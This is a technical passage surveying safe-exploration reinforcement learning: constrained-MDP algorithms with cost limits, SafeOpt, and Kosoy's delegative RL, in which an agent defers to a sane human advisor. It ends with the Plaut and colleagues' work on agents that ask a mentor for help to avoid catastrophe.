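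At the start there may be no such policy, because every action is untried and so its estimated cost is too high. The designer has to supply a baseline, a policy whose expected cost c₀ is known to be strictly below the limit τ. The agent follows only the baseline until its inflated estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. After that, it can mix in other actions.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) argue in *DOPE* that the agent needs a baseline policy already known to be safe, because the constraint must hold even in the first episode, when the agent has no data about which policies are safe. The baseline need not earn much reward or visit much of the environment, so it can be a clumsy routine that an engineer already trusts.

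With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never uses a policy that exceeds the limit, and its regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀), plus a term that doesn't grow with K. This bound is larger than OptCMDP's by a factor of H/(τ − c₀). If an episode has 20 steps and the baseline stays 1 unit below the limit, the factor is 20, and the agent may need 400 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. The bound is divided by τ − c₀ because that gap limits how much extra cost the agent can incur while exploring.

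"Zero violation" refers to expected costs. If the limit is 0.2 collisions per episode, an agent with zero violation may still cause 200 collisions in 1,000 episodes. The error rate δ is the probability that the agent ever uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, not the probability of a collision.

### How an agent pays for an experiment

A small example shows how the baseline lets the agent explore. Each episode has one step, the cost limit is 0.2, and the baseline action has an expected cost of 0.1. A second action may give more reward, but the agent has never tried it and knows only that its cost lies between 0 and 1.

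An optimistic agent assumes a cost of 0 and takes the new action immediately. Suppose the action always costs 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) after n trials at an error rate of 0.05. The lowest plausible cost is only 0.04 after two trials and first exceeds 0.2 after the third, so the agent incurs a cost of 1 three times before it has any reason to hold back.

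A pessimistic agent assumes that the new action has a cost of 1. If it takes that action with probability p, it calculates an expected cost of 0.1(1 − p) + p, which is at most 0.2 when p is at most 1/9. The agent can therefore try the new action in one episode out of nine. With a baseline cost of 0.19, it could do so in only one out of 81, and with a baseline cost of exactly 0.2, it could never try the action.

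Now suppose that the new action turns out to cost 0.1 on average. The agent can use it freely once the estimate plus the margin is no more than 0.2, which takes 185 trials. At one trial in nine episodes, this is about 1,665 episodes. An agent that replans after every trial gets there sooner. Its upper bound on the cost falls below 1 after three trials, so it can afford the action more and more often. With the same margins it would need only about 350 episodes. (An agent that checks its bound hundreds of times also has hundreds of chances to be wrong, so a valid proof requires somewhat wider margins.)

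OptPess-LP has much wider margins. For a run of 100,000 episodes with δ = 0.05, its formulas restrict the agent to the baseline for about the first 28,800 episodes. After that, they assign the untried action a cost of about 8.5, although no cost can exceed 1, so the agent can try it in only about one episode out of 170.

Bura and colleagues saw this kind of delay when they implemented OptPess-LP, which had been published without experiments. The regret grew linearly for a long time because the algorithm "ends up choosing the base policy for long sequences". Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the baseline, the reward bonus and the cost penalty, but adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities in its confidence set, as UCRL2 does. This improves the regret bound by a factor of √S, still with zero constraint violation with high probability. In their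 simulations, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier algorithms.

Designers who have no baseline can use a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, called OptPess-PrimalDual. It requires a cost below the limit that some policy is known to achieve, but not the policy itself. The agent plans with a limit stricter than the real one and relaxes it over time. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but the total is again a signed sum, so savings in later episodes can offset early excesses. With six states, two actions, 20 steps and an achievable cost 1 below the limit, that constant is equivalent to roughly 70 million episodes at the maximum violation, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

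### Posterior sampling under a cost limit

Posterior sampling is harder to combine with a constraint than optimism is, because the agent may sample an environment in which no policy meets the limit. It then needs another rule for choosing what to do. An optimistic agent can always find a policy that seems to meet the limit, as long as its confidence set contains the true environment.

In Safe PSRL, Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every environment the prior allows has a policy with an expected cost of at most c₀, which is below the limit. The designer must know c₀ but doesn't have to know a safe policy. The agent knows the rewards and costs and is uncertain only about the transition probabilities.

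Safe PSRL turns the limit into a price. In each episode the agent does the following.

1. It draws transition probabilities from its posterior.
2. It computes the policy that maximizes reward minus price times cost in the drawn environment. This is an ordinary MDP without a constraint, so the agent can work backwards from the last step.
3. It compares the policy's expected cost in the drawn environment with a tightened limit. If the cost is higher, the price tends to rise, and if it is lower, the price falls.
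4. It follows the policy for the episode and updates its posterior.

The weight on cost starts at zero, so the agent ignores cost in the first episode. It then overcorrects. With six states, two actions and 20 steps, the algorithm initially tightens the limit by about 10,500, although no episode can cost more than 20. If the limit is 1 unit above c₀, the weight in the second episode is about 370 units of reward per unit of cost. An episode yields at most 20 units of reward, so the agent now focuses almost exclusively on minimizing cost. The tightening fades only gradually.

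Safe PSRL's guarantee allows this behaviour. Its regret is of order H^2.5·S√(AK)/(τ − c₀), and its total violation stays below a constant. Both are averages over the prior, so violations in an improbable environment hardly affect them. The violation is also a signed sum, so later episodes below the cost limit can offset a violation in the first episode. For the same six states, the constant corresponds to about 580,000 episodes at the maximum violation, again before constants and logarithms. That is far fewer than for OptPess-PrimalDual, but the guarantee is weaker because it doesn't hold with high probability in each environment.

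*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) drops both the resets and the assumption that every draw allows a permissible policy. Its algorithm, PSCONRL, draws transition probabilities and solves the linear program for them. If no policy meets the limit in the drawn environment, the agent acts uniformly at random until the next draw. A revised algorithm in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) explores more systematically in such cases, by taking the quickest route to the state it has visited least.

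PSCONRL's extra exploration addresses a flaw in an earlier posterior-sampling algorithm, which ignored the cost limit whenever it sampled an environment in which the limit couldn't be met. In a two-state simulation by Provodin and colleagues, the earlier algorithm then chose the best unconstrained action, whose effects it already knew. It therefore learned nothing, kept sampling the wrong environments and went far over the limit. PSCONRL learned the unknown probability, and its average cost stayed around the limit.

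But the agent ignores cost while it explores in this way. The proof allows up to about 2DS√(AT) steps of this in a run of T steps, where D is the diameter, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and a million steps, the limit is about 283,000 steps, more than a quarter of the run.

The theorem in the 2024 paper bounds both the regret and the violation, averaged over the prior, by order DS√(AT) up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that the environment is communicating and that some policy, which the designer need not know, stays below every limit by a fixed amount γ. It also requires a long run. With γ = 0.1 and the numbers above, that means at least on the order of 20 billion steps, even ignoring the logarithmic factor.

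The paper defines violation as the sum of the excesses at every step whose cost is above the limit, without subtracting the shortfalls at steps below it. The theorem can't bound this total. If the limit is 0.2 and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every fifth step and 0 at the others, it meets the limit exactly on average, but each fifth step adds 0.8 to the total, which therefore grows in proportion to time. The proof sketch sums signed differences, so it supports a bound only on the net excess.

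| Algorithm | Attitude to unknown costs | What the designer must supply | Total violation | How the bounds hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Optimistic | Nothing, but some policy must meet the limit | Order √K, no offsetting | With high probability |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE | Pessimistic | A safe baseline and its cost | Zero | With high probability |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | Optimistic, with a tightened limit | An achievable cost below the limit | Constant, offsetting allowed | With high probability |
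| Safe PSRL | Random draw, with a tightened limit | A prior and a cost achievable in every environment it allows | Constant, offsetting allowed | On average over the prior |
| PSCONRL | Random draw | A prior over communicating environments | Order √T, offsetting allowed | On average over the prior |

All six algorithms have regret of order √K or √T. Their other guarantees depend on what the designer knows. Only the two that start from a safe baseline keep every episode's policy within the cost limit.

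C-UCRL, by Zheng and Ratliff, is a similar algorithm for environments without resets. It also has zero constraint violation, but its regret grows as T^(3/4), and it needs a safe policy, known transition probabilities, and an ergodic environment.

### Experiments on Mars and with a box

*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compared two posterior-sampling algorithms with three that rely on confidence bounds: one optimistic about both reward and cost, one pessimistic about cost (C-UCRL), and one optimistic about transition probabilities. All the tests used small grids in which the agent walks from a start to a goal and then begins again.

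In the Marsrover grids, each visit to a cell representing a steep slope has a cost of 1. The best policy randomly mixes a direct route across the slopes with a detour around them. The limit on average cost per step was 0.2 on the 4 × 4 grid (100 runs) and 0.1 on the 8 × 8 grid (30 runs). Every algorithm compared eventually found the best mixture, and the one that was optimistic about both reward and cost found it fastest. C-UCRL took longer but stayed within the limit while it learned, even though the experimenters had replaced its safe baseline with random actions.

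The posterior-sampling algorithms were also slow here, and considerably slower with 64 states than with 16. They have to learn the probability of each next state for every state and action, and the number of these probabilities grows with the square of the number of states.

The Box grid comes from a set of AI safety test environments that Leike and others published in 2017. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it aside from the left, which takes longer but leaves the box where the agent can move it back. The agent can also take a faster route, but then it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. Every step costs 1 while the box is in a corner. The limit was again 0.2, with 30 runs.

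The optimistic algorithm and C-UCRL reached the reward of the careful route after roughly 600,000 steps and stayed on it. The posterior-sampling algorithms took a little longer but then found the best mixture and earned slightly more. Provodin and colleagues count this as a success for posterior sampling and describe the other two algorithms as stuck with a suboptimal solution.

Someone who cares about the box would reverse this ranking, because the careful route has a cost of zero, while the best policy under the limit sometimes takes the fast route and traps the box. The environment is meant to represent side effects that are hard to undo, such as breaking a vase. An agent with a limit of 0.2 learns to break the vase as often as the limit allows if doing so gets it to the goal faster.

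In later tests on the same three grids, PSCONRL had lower regret than its competitors almost everywhere. On the Marsrover grids, its violations were comparable to those of C-UCRL. In the 2024 tests, two competing algorithms ran only on the smallest grid, for ten runs each, because they needed too much computation. For one of them, planning time per episode grows with (S²A)⁴, which is about a trillion for 16 states and four actions.

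These grids were fixed in advance, not drawn from the agent's prior, so the results are some evidence that PSCONRL works in individual environments. Its theorem doesn't establish this, but Provodin and colleagues conjecture that a bound of the same size holds there too. The agent could always start again after reaching the goal, so the experiments provide no evidence about costs that end the run.

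### Growing a safe set from what is nearby

A pessimistic agent in a constrained MDP learns the cost of an action only by taking it, and its first attempts use up part of the difference between the baseline's cost and the limit. The agent could avoid this if it could infer the cost of an untried action from the costs of similar ones. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for tuning the settings of a machine, is based on this idea.

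SafeOpt starts with a few settings that the designer knows to be safe. It assumes that safety varies smoothly, so a small change in a setting has only a limited effect on safety. The agent measures a setting in the safe set, computes a confidence bound, and adds every nearby setting that must be safe given the bound and the smoothness assumption. It then measures within the larger set, focusing on settings that might be the best or might allow the set to grow further. With high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting.

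For example, suppose a rover must not drive on slopes steeper than 25 degrees, and its designer knows that the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. The rover measures 10 degrees where it stands, with a margin of error of 2 degrees, so the slope there is at most 12 degrees. Every point within 2.6 metres is safe, since 12 + 2.6 × 5 = 25. The rover drives to the edge of this circle and measures 15 degrees, with the same margin of error, so every point within 1.6 metres of its new position is also safe.

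Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the method to MDPs in 2016. In an MDP, a state can be harmless and still have no safe exit. Their agent therefore enters a new state only if it can also return to the states it knows through states it has shown to be safe. This check requires the agent to know where each action leads, and it is uncertain only about how safe each state is.

Smoothness lets the agent check whether a state is safe before entering it, so it doesn't have to enter unsafe states to learn which ones they are. The designer can therefore go beyond limiting expected cost and require that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the whole run.

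This protection depends on the terrain being as smooth as the method assumes. Near a cliff, the slope may go from 10 degrees to 90 within a metre, and the rover will classify the edge as safe. The confidence bounds don't reveal the error, because they are still correct at the points the rover has measured. Related methods use smooth statistical models of the environment or of the agent's long-run reward, and Efroni and colleagues describe these methods' safety guarantees as approximate.

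In some problems, also, no action is near any other. In the two-action example, the agent learns nothing about *b* from the reward for *a*, so a safe set that starts with *a* never grows.

### When a cost of 1 means destruction

In the pessimistic agent's example, the new action could cost up to 1. Suppose it always costs 1, and that a cost of 1 means the agent is destroyed. The agent takes the action with probability 1/9 in each episode, so it has about a 91% chance of being destroyed within 20 episodes. Yet its expected cost is at most 0.2 in every episode, which is within the limit, so its violation as defined in a theorem like the one for OptPess-LP would be zero.

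The baseline isn't safe in this case either, since an expected cost of 0.1 now means that it destroys the agent in one episode out of ten. A designer who wanted to prevent this would choose a much lower limit. Keeping the risk below 1% over 10,000 episodes requires a limit of about one in a million per episode. If the baseline uses half of that, the agent can take a possibly fatal action in only about one of every two million episodes, so it will almost certainly never try it.

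Showing with 95% confidence that an action destroys the agent less than once in a million times takes about three million trials without a failure, so the agent can't practically establish that the action is safe by trying it. Confidence bounds work well for costs that the agent can incur many times and average, but they are of little use for an event that must not happen even once.

Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this. OptPess-LP and DOPE need a baseline whose cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero and costs can't be negative. A pessimistic agent with a limit of zero also can't experiment with actions that might be harmful, because it can take only those already known to be harmless.

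Like the theorems for PSRL and UCRL2, these theorems require either resets or, for PSCONRL, a communicating environment. Neither condition holds for a robot that destroys itself in the first episode, so the theorems don't apply to it.

An expected cost can also hide rare disasters short of destruction. If an episode has 20 steps, a policy that causes one collision in every fifth episode has an expected cost of 0.2. So does a policy that causes no collisions in 99 episodes and 20 in the hundredth. Both policies therefore satisfy the same limits on expected cost, although a hospital or an insurer would not consider them equivalent.

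A limit on expected cost therefore suits harms that are frequent, small and repairable, such as wear on a motor, delays in a network or hard braking that annoys passengers. For these harms, zero violation with high probability is valuable, and a pessimistic agent with a baseline can provide it from the first episode. When a harm would end the run, most of the protection comes from the prior knowledge built into the baseline before the agent began to learn.

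## Posterior sampling with an advisor: delegative reinforcement learning

A baseline policy contains only what the designer knew before learning began. The designer can also let the agent consult a person while it learns. Kosoy calls this delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) and proves a regret bound for it that doesn't require resets or a trap-free environment. The agent is a modified PSRL agent that still draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but before each action it checks whether a trusted advisor might take the same action. If it isn't sure, it lets the advisor act.

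### What the agent knows

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions. In each round the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. The advisor's action affects the environment exactly as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both that action and the next state. The reward depends only on the state, and the agent knows the reward function.

The agent starts with a list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes the environment's transition probabilities and how often the advisor takes each action in each state, so realizability has to hold for both the environment and the advisor. In every hypothesis, the advisor behaves sensibly for the environment described, so the agent can learn about a danger by watching the advisor avoid it.

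This is how DRL avoids the mirror-image argument. A sensible advisor presses left in the left-safe environment and right in the right-safe one, so the agent can identify its environment by delegating once and observing which button the advisor presses.

### A sane advisor

Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane for an environment if, in every state,

- it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still available, and
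- it takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The long-run value is the limit of the discounted value as γ approaches 1. Only entering a trap lowers it. A mistake that loses a thousand rewards doesn't, because that loss is negligible over an endless future. "Optimal" means optimal for every sufficiently long horizon.

The requirement about optimal actions is mild, since ε can be 0.01. In a bandit, where no pull does lasting harm, even an advisor that pulls arms at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so it must learn to outperform the advisor. The requirement about traps is much stricter, because the advisor must always avoid them.

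A sane advisor may still gamble, as the Bayes-optimal agent does, because long-run value is an average over outcomes. If *b* is known to turn out well with probability 0.61, a sane advisor must sometimes take it, whereas at 0.59 *b* would count as a trap. A 2018 post, *Dimensional regret without resets*, considers environments in which long-run value cannot be lost even by bad luck. Extending that condition to DRL would require more of the advisor.

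### The algorithm

The designer chooses a threshold η and an interval length T. The agent then repeats the following steps.

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and finds the best policy for it.
2. In each of the next T rounds, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
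3. After each round it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η, and rescales the rest.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that all the survivors say the advisor might take. It delegates when there is no such action.

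As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, that hypothesis prevents it from acting on its own in any way that the advisor never would. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't enter one on its own either, even if it doesn't know why an action is safe.

In the forum discussion *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, a reader asked whether the agent takes an action only after seeing the human advisor take it in the same state. Kosoy replied that the agent generalizes. The advisor's action in one state can refute a hypothesis about many others, so the bound on the number of delegations depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

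### DRL in the two-action example

Suppose the agent thinks *b* is equally likely to be good or fatal. If *b* is fatal, the advisor always takes *a*. If *b* is good, the advisor takes *b* with probability 0.1. This advisor is sane in both cases for any ε below 0.1, since delaying *b* loses only a few rewards. The threshold η is 0.05.

When the agent draws the fatal hypothesis, it plans to take *a*. The advisor might take *a* under either hypothesis, so the agent takes it itself and learns nothing. When the agent draws the good hypothesis, it plans to take *b*. The advisor never takes *b* under the fatal hypothesis, so the agent delegates.

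Each time the advisor responds with *a*, the odds that *b* is good are multiplied by 0.9. After n such responses, the probability that *b* is good is 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ). This is 5.5% after 27 delegations and 4.97% after 28, at which point the agent discards the hypothesis that *b* is good and takes *a* forever.

If *b* is fatal, the agent always delegates 28 times and never enters the trap, whereas ordinary posterior sampling almost surely enters it eventually. If *b* is good, the advisor will probably take it within 28 delegations, and the agent then receives 1 forever. But with probability 0.9²⁸, about 5%, the advisor takes *a* every time. The agent then wrongly discards the hypothesis that *b* is good and loses 0.4 in every later round.

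A threshold of 0.001 reduces this error to about 0.1% and requires only 38 more delegations when *b* is fatal. But if the advisor is more hesitant and takes *b* only once in 1,000 opportunities when *b* is good, the agent needs about 2,900 delegations to get below the original threshold.

### Why the agent discards unlikely hypotheses

According to Kosoy, discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Without this step, a one-in-a-billion hypothesis that the advisor never opens doors would make the agent delegate at every door until evidence refuted it. The proof also requires each delegation to provide a minimum amount of information, and a delegation that tests only such an unlikely hypothesis provides almost none.

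In the two-action example, discarding made the agent safer because it removed the hypothesis that led it to take *b*. But the agent can also discard a hypothesis that keeps it safe. Suppose a light flashes in each round with probability 0.6 if *b* is good and 0.4 if *b* is fatal. Even if *b* is fatal, a chance run of flashes may push the probability of the fatal hypothesis below 0.05. The agent then discards the only hypothesis that kept it from taking *b*, and takes *b* without asking the advisor. The chance of this is at most 1 in 19, by the same rule that limits such errors for Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent.

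With N hypotheses, the agent discards the true one with probability at most η(N − 1), averaged over which hypothesis is true. This bound also limits the chance that the agent ever enters a trap by its own action, which UCRL2's error rate δ does not do. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the limit is 0.9% on average and 9% for any particular hypothesis.

Because the check is based on the advisor's behaviour, it also covers some harms that the reward omits. If the advisor would never drive over someone's foot, the agent won't do so on its own as long as it hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. But the check doesn't account for how often the advisor does something. If a human driver cuts a corner once a month, the agent may cut every corner if that earns more reward.

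The check also depends on some probabilities being exactly zero. If a designer allows for human error by modeling the advisor as having at least a one-in-a-billion chance of taking each action, no hypothesis can block any action. The agent then never delegates and behaves like ordinary PSRL, which can fall into traps. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because an advisor with any chance of entering a trap is not sane.

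### The regret bound

The bound measures regret as a share of the maximum possible discounted reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. Let L = 1/(1 − γ) be the length of the horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, and let A be the number of actions. Kosoy proves that the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + t/T + √(T ln N / (ηL)) + (T ln N / (η²L)) · (1/ε + A) ],

where C is an unspecified constant. The quantity t measures how fast the best achievable value changes with γ. It is roughly the number of rewards that a non-fatal mistake can cost. If *b* is good in the two-action example, t is 0.4, which is what the agent loses by putting off *b* for one round. Unlike UCRL2's diameter, t stays finite when the environment contains traps.

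| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis, after which it could lose everything |
| t/T | An interval may end in a worse state than the best policy would have reached, and recovering costs about t rewards |
| √(T ln N / (ηL)) | The agent follows wrong hypotheses until the rewards expose them |
| (T ln N / (η²L)) · (1/ε + A) | The advisor may choose poorly, and one delegation can spoil a whole interval |

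The factor ln N measures the agent's initial uncertainty. Each delegation reduces that uncertainty by at least an amount of order ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N/(ηε). For the two-action example, the explicit formula in the proof gives a bound of about 365 delegations. The actual average is about 19, so the bound can be very loose.

A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but allows more delegations. Longer intervals reduce the cost of switching between policies but make each wrong draw and each delegation more expensive. The best compromise is for η to shrink as L^(−1/4) and for T to grow as L^(1/4). The regret under every one of the N hypotheses is then less than

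C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) / L ]^(1/4).

This share goes to zero as L grows, and the number of lost rewards grows only as L^(3/4). Unlike PSRL's bound, this one also holds when the fatal hypothesis is true.

However, the bound is informative only for very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, the expression in brackets is 3.8 × 10⁸/L. Regret can never exceed 1, so the horizon must be above about 4 × 10⁸ steps, or 12 years at one step per second, before the bound rules anything out. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. Doubling the number of hypotheses to 20 multiplies both horizons by about 83.

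At the longer horizon of 3.8 trillion steps, the recommended threshold is about 0.001 and each interval lasts about 1,100 steps. Again with C = 1, the agent delegates at most 6.3 million times with probability at least 80%. That many delegations would be about one step in 600,000, but still a lot of work for one advisor.

The designer also has to know the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it. An agent tuned for a million steps has no guarantee of low average regret over a trillion.

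### From a soft maximizer to a merely sane advisor

DRL grew out of an earlier forum post, Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent's task is harder but its advisor is better. The environment need not be an MDP, and the agent never sees the reward. The advisor knows the environment and the reward. It is a soft maximizer, so it takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. A parameter β measures how strongly the advisor prefers better actions, and the theorem requires β to grow faster than L^(2/3).

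A commenter explained where this exponent comes from. The agent acts on its own only when it expects to lose less than 1/(βL^(1/3)), so over L rounds its own choices lose at most about L^(2/3)/β. It delegates in about L^(2/3) rounds and loses about 1/β in each, which also adds up to about L^(2/3)/β. The total loss goes to zero only if β grows faster than L^(2/3).

Kosoy illustrated the result with three actions: one leads to a trap, one wastes a round, and one gives a reward of 1. With a horizon of a million steps and β = 100,000, the advisor takes the trap action with a probability of roughly e^(−100,000), because the trap forfeits nearly all the reward. A wasted round loses only a millionth of the total, so the advisor prefers the rewarding action to the wasteful one by a factor of only about 1.1. On its own, the advisor earns little more than half the available reward. But over 10,000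 delegations, it takes the rewarding action about 500 more times than the wasteful one, far more than chance would explain. The agent can therefore identify the rewarding action without having seen a reward, and choose it every time from then on.

A reader called Tom objected that a soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, including those that lead to traps. An agent that delegates to it therefore has a positive probability p of entering a trap, so its regret should be at least proportional to pL, which is linear in the horizon L. Kosoy replied that the advisor's and agent's policies both depend on the horizon. As L grows, the advisor becomes more careful and p goes to zero, so pL can grow more slowly than L.

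This reply is correct for the theorem, but the theorem only covers advisors who become more careful as the stakes rise. Tom's objection holds for a human who makes fatal mistakes at a fixed rate. If that rate is one in a million delegations, 6.3 million delegations will almost certainly include at least one fatal mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) then showed that a much clumsier advisor is enough if the agent can see the reward and the environment is a finite MDP. This advisor only has to avoid traps and sometimes take a nearly optimal action. The number of lost rewards grows as L^(3/4) instead of L^(2/3), or about 32,000 instead of 10,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants. The 2019 paper keeps this rate and adds the explicit dependence on N, ε, t and the number of actions. Tom's objection no longer applies to the theorem, because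 a sane advisor never enters a trap, but this is even harder for a human to satisfy than the requirement that the probability shrink to zero.

The assumption is less demanding if safety is judged by the advisor's beliefs. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an advisor that is uncertain about the environment and acts sensibly on its beliefs. If the agent correctly regards those beliefs as calibrated, it eventually does as well as anyone with the same beliefs could expect. Kosoy says this is arguably the best one can hope for. This guarantee does not protect the agent from dangers the advisor doesn't know about.

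The 2017 post also covers corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the advisor stop being reliable, for instance because somebody has tampered with them. The theorem assumes that the advisor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and that there are good actions that avoid corruption. It supports the conclusion that corruption becomes improbable over long horizons when it would deprive the agent of much of its reward. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, goes further and claims that under such assumptions nobody will ever tamper with the agent's reward or advice. That claim is too strong, because the theorem bounds regret and the agent can still discard the true hypothesis.

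### Does the result cover only ergodic environments?

Michael Cohen, who helped prove the theorem about destroyed agents, commented on the 2017 post that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs. One of the proofs removes every state the agent cannot reach from the start, and Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state.

The objection fails as stated. Removing unreachable states doesn't remove traps, because a trap is dangerous only if the agent can reach it. The two-action example is not ergodic, yet it satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

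But the theorem does assume a kind of recoverability. As long as the agent takes only actions that a sane advisor might take, each mistake loses only a limited amount of reward. The advisor keeps the agent away from the traps, and elsewhere the agent can learn by making mistakes, as in the classical theorems. In effect, DRL assumes recoverability only in the part of the environment that the advisor is willing to enter, whereas the classical theorems assume it everywhere.

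In *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, Kosoy acknowledged problems with going beyond finite MDPs and similar environments. The suggested solution was to assume that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back takes too long, except in catastrophes. Another participant replied that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that seem reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately and give an approximate guarantee. This is a conjecture about the world, though a plausible one for a warehouse robot, which can turn back from a wrong aisle.

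Some extra assumption is necessary. *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* describes two environments that no agent with a merely sane advisor can learn to handle. Mistakes in these environments have small, delayed effects, and after one particular action it is too late to correct them.

A box-packing robot illustrates the difficulty. It can pack boxes in one of two ways, and it learns which was right only after shipping them all. One badly packed box is a minor loss, so a sane advisor may pack either way, and watching the advisor doesn't show the robot which way is right. The robot may therefore pack a million boxes wrongly before it gets any feedback. The post considers requiring the advisor to avoid small, distant losses too, but this might be too strong a requirement. Kosoy hoped instead to use incomplete models, which leave part of the environment unspecified, for example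 by treating that part as an opponent that may do anything.

### Advisors who cannot prevent a catastrophe

A sane advisor must already know how to avoid every trap. If a catastrophe might happen in any round until someone prevents it, every delay loses long-run value, so a sane advisor has to act optimally immediately. Kosoy called these assumptions unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves.

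*Catastrophe mitigation using DRL*, which Kosoy posted in November 2017, relaxes the requirement. It divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. The advisor must still be sane in the safe states, but it may lose long-run value at a small rate δ per round in the dangerous ones. If the horizon is long compared with both the average time between catastrophes and the time τ that the best policy needs to reach safety, the regret is of order δ·τ^(1/4)·L^(3/4).

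In Kosoy's example, reaching safety requires entering a secret code of n binary digits. In each round, one can add a digit or erase the last one, and there is a probability δ of catastrophe. Entering a wrong code also causes a catastrophe. The advisor adds and erases digits at random, but it can tell whether a complete code is right. It almost always erases a wrong code and sometimes enters the right one.

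With n = 30 and δ = 1/n⁵, or about one in 24 million, the advisor would need on the order of a billion rounds to find the code by itself, so a catastrophe would be almost certain. Somebody who knew the code could type it in 30 rounds, at a risk of about one in 800,000. The agent has a fixed list of candidate codes. It can type one and then delegate, to see whether the advisor enters it or erases it, so the advisor only has to recognize a good plan. Kosoy compares this to Paul Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent, which does what its overseer would approve of.

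For a horizon of order n⁶, the theorem bounds the agent's risk of catastrophe by an amount of order n^(−1/4). The agent's risk therefore goes to zero as the codes get longer, while the advisor's risk goes to 1. But the convergence is slow. If the constant is 1, the bound is 43% for n = 30 and 10% for n = 10,000.

Kosoy has also proposed dropping the requirement that the advisor be perfectly safe. *Value learning is only asymptotically safe* proposes keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's instead. If the advisor loses long-run value very slowly, any policy close enough to the advisor's must also lose it slowly. This would replace the all-or-nothing check with a gradual one that also accounts for how often the advisor cuts corners. The agent would then aim for the best policy that stays close enough to the advisor's, which could be worse than the best policy overall.

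A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises the concern that an agent that picks the most effective human-like action at every step may end up following a plan that no human would endorse. According to the commenter, Kosoy replied that a later variant, timeline-based DRL, avoids this problem because it relies on the human to judge expected utility as well as to demonstrate actions.

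## Asking for help without a prior over environments

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and advisor, and must keep a posterior over them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that needs neither. It has no model of its environment, never observes a reward and isn't optimistic about untried actions. It copies what a mentor did in similar situations and asks the mentor when it has seen nothing similar.

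For this to work, the mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The 2024 paper proves that the agent can then avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the result to reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step, the agent observes an input, such as an X-ray image, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe over the whole run. A payoff of 0.9999 at every step gives a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 1,000 steps, but less than a 1% chance for 50,000.

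Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving T steps minus the agent's. The classical theorems require only that average regret per step go to zero. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as T grows, which they call subconstant regret. The designer fixes T in advance, and the agent follows stricter rules when T is larger, so this doesn't mean that the agent becomes safer during a run. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks for help on a smaller fraction of steps as T grows.

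The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor.

### When advice carries over to similar situations

The paper's central assumption is called local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a for that input. The assumption is that, for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

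|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If the agent is in situation x but does what the mentor would do in x′, its chance of surviving the step changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

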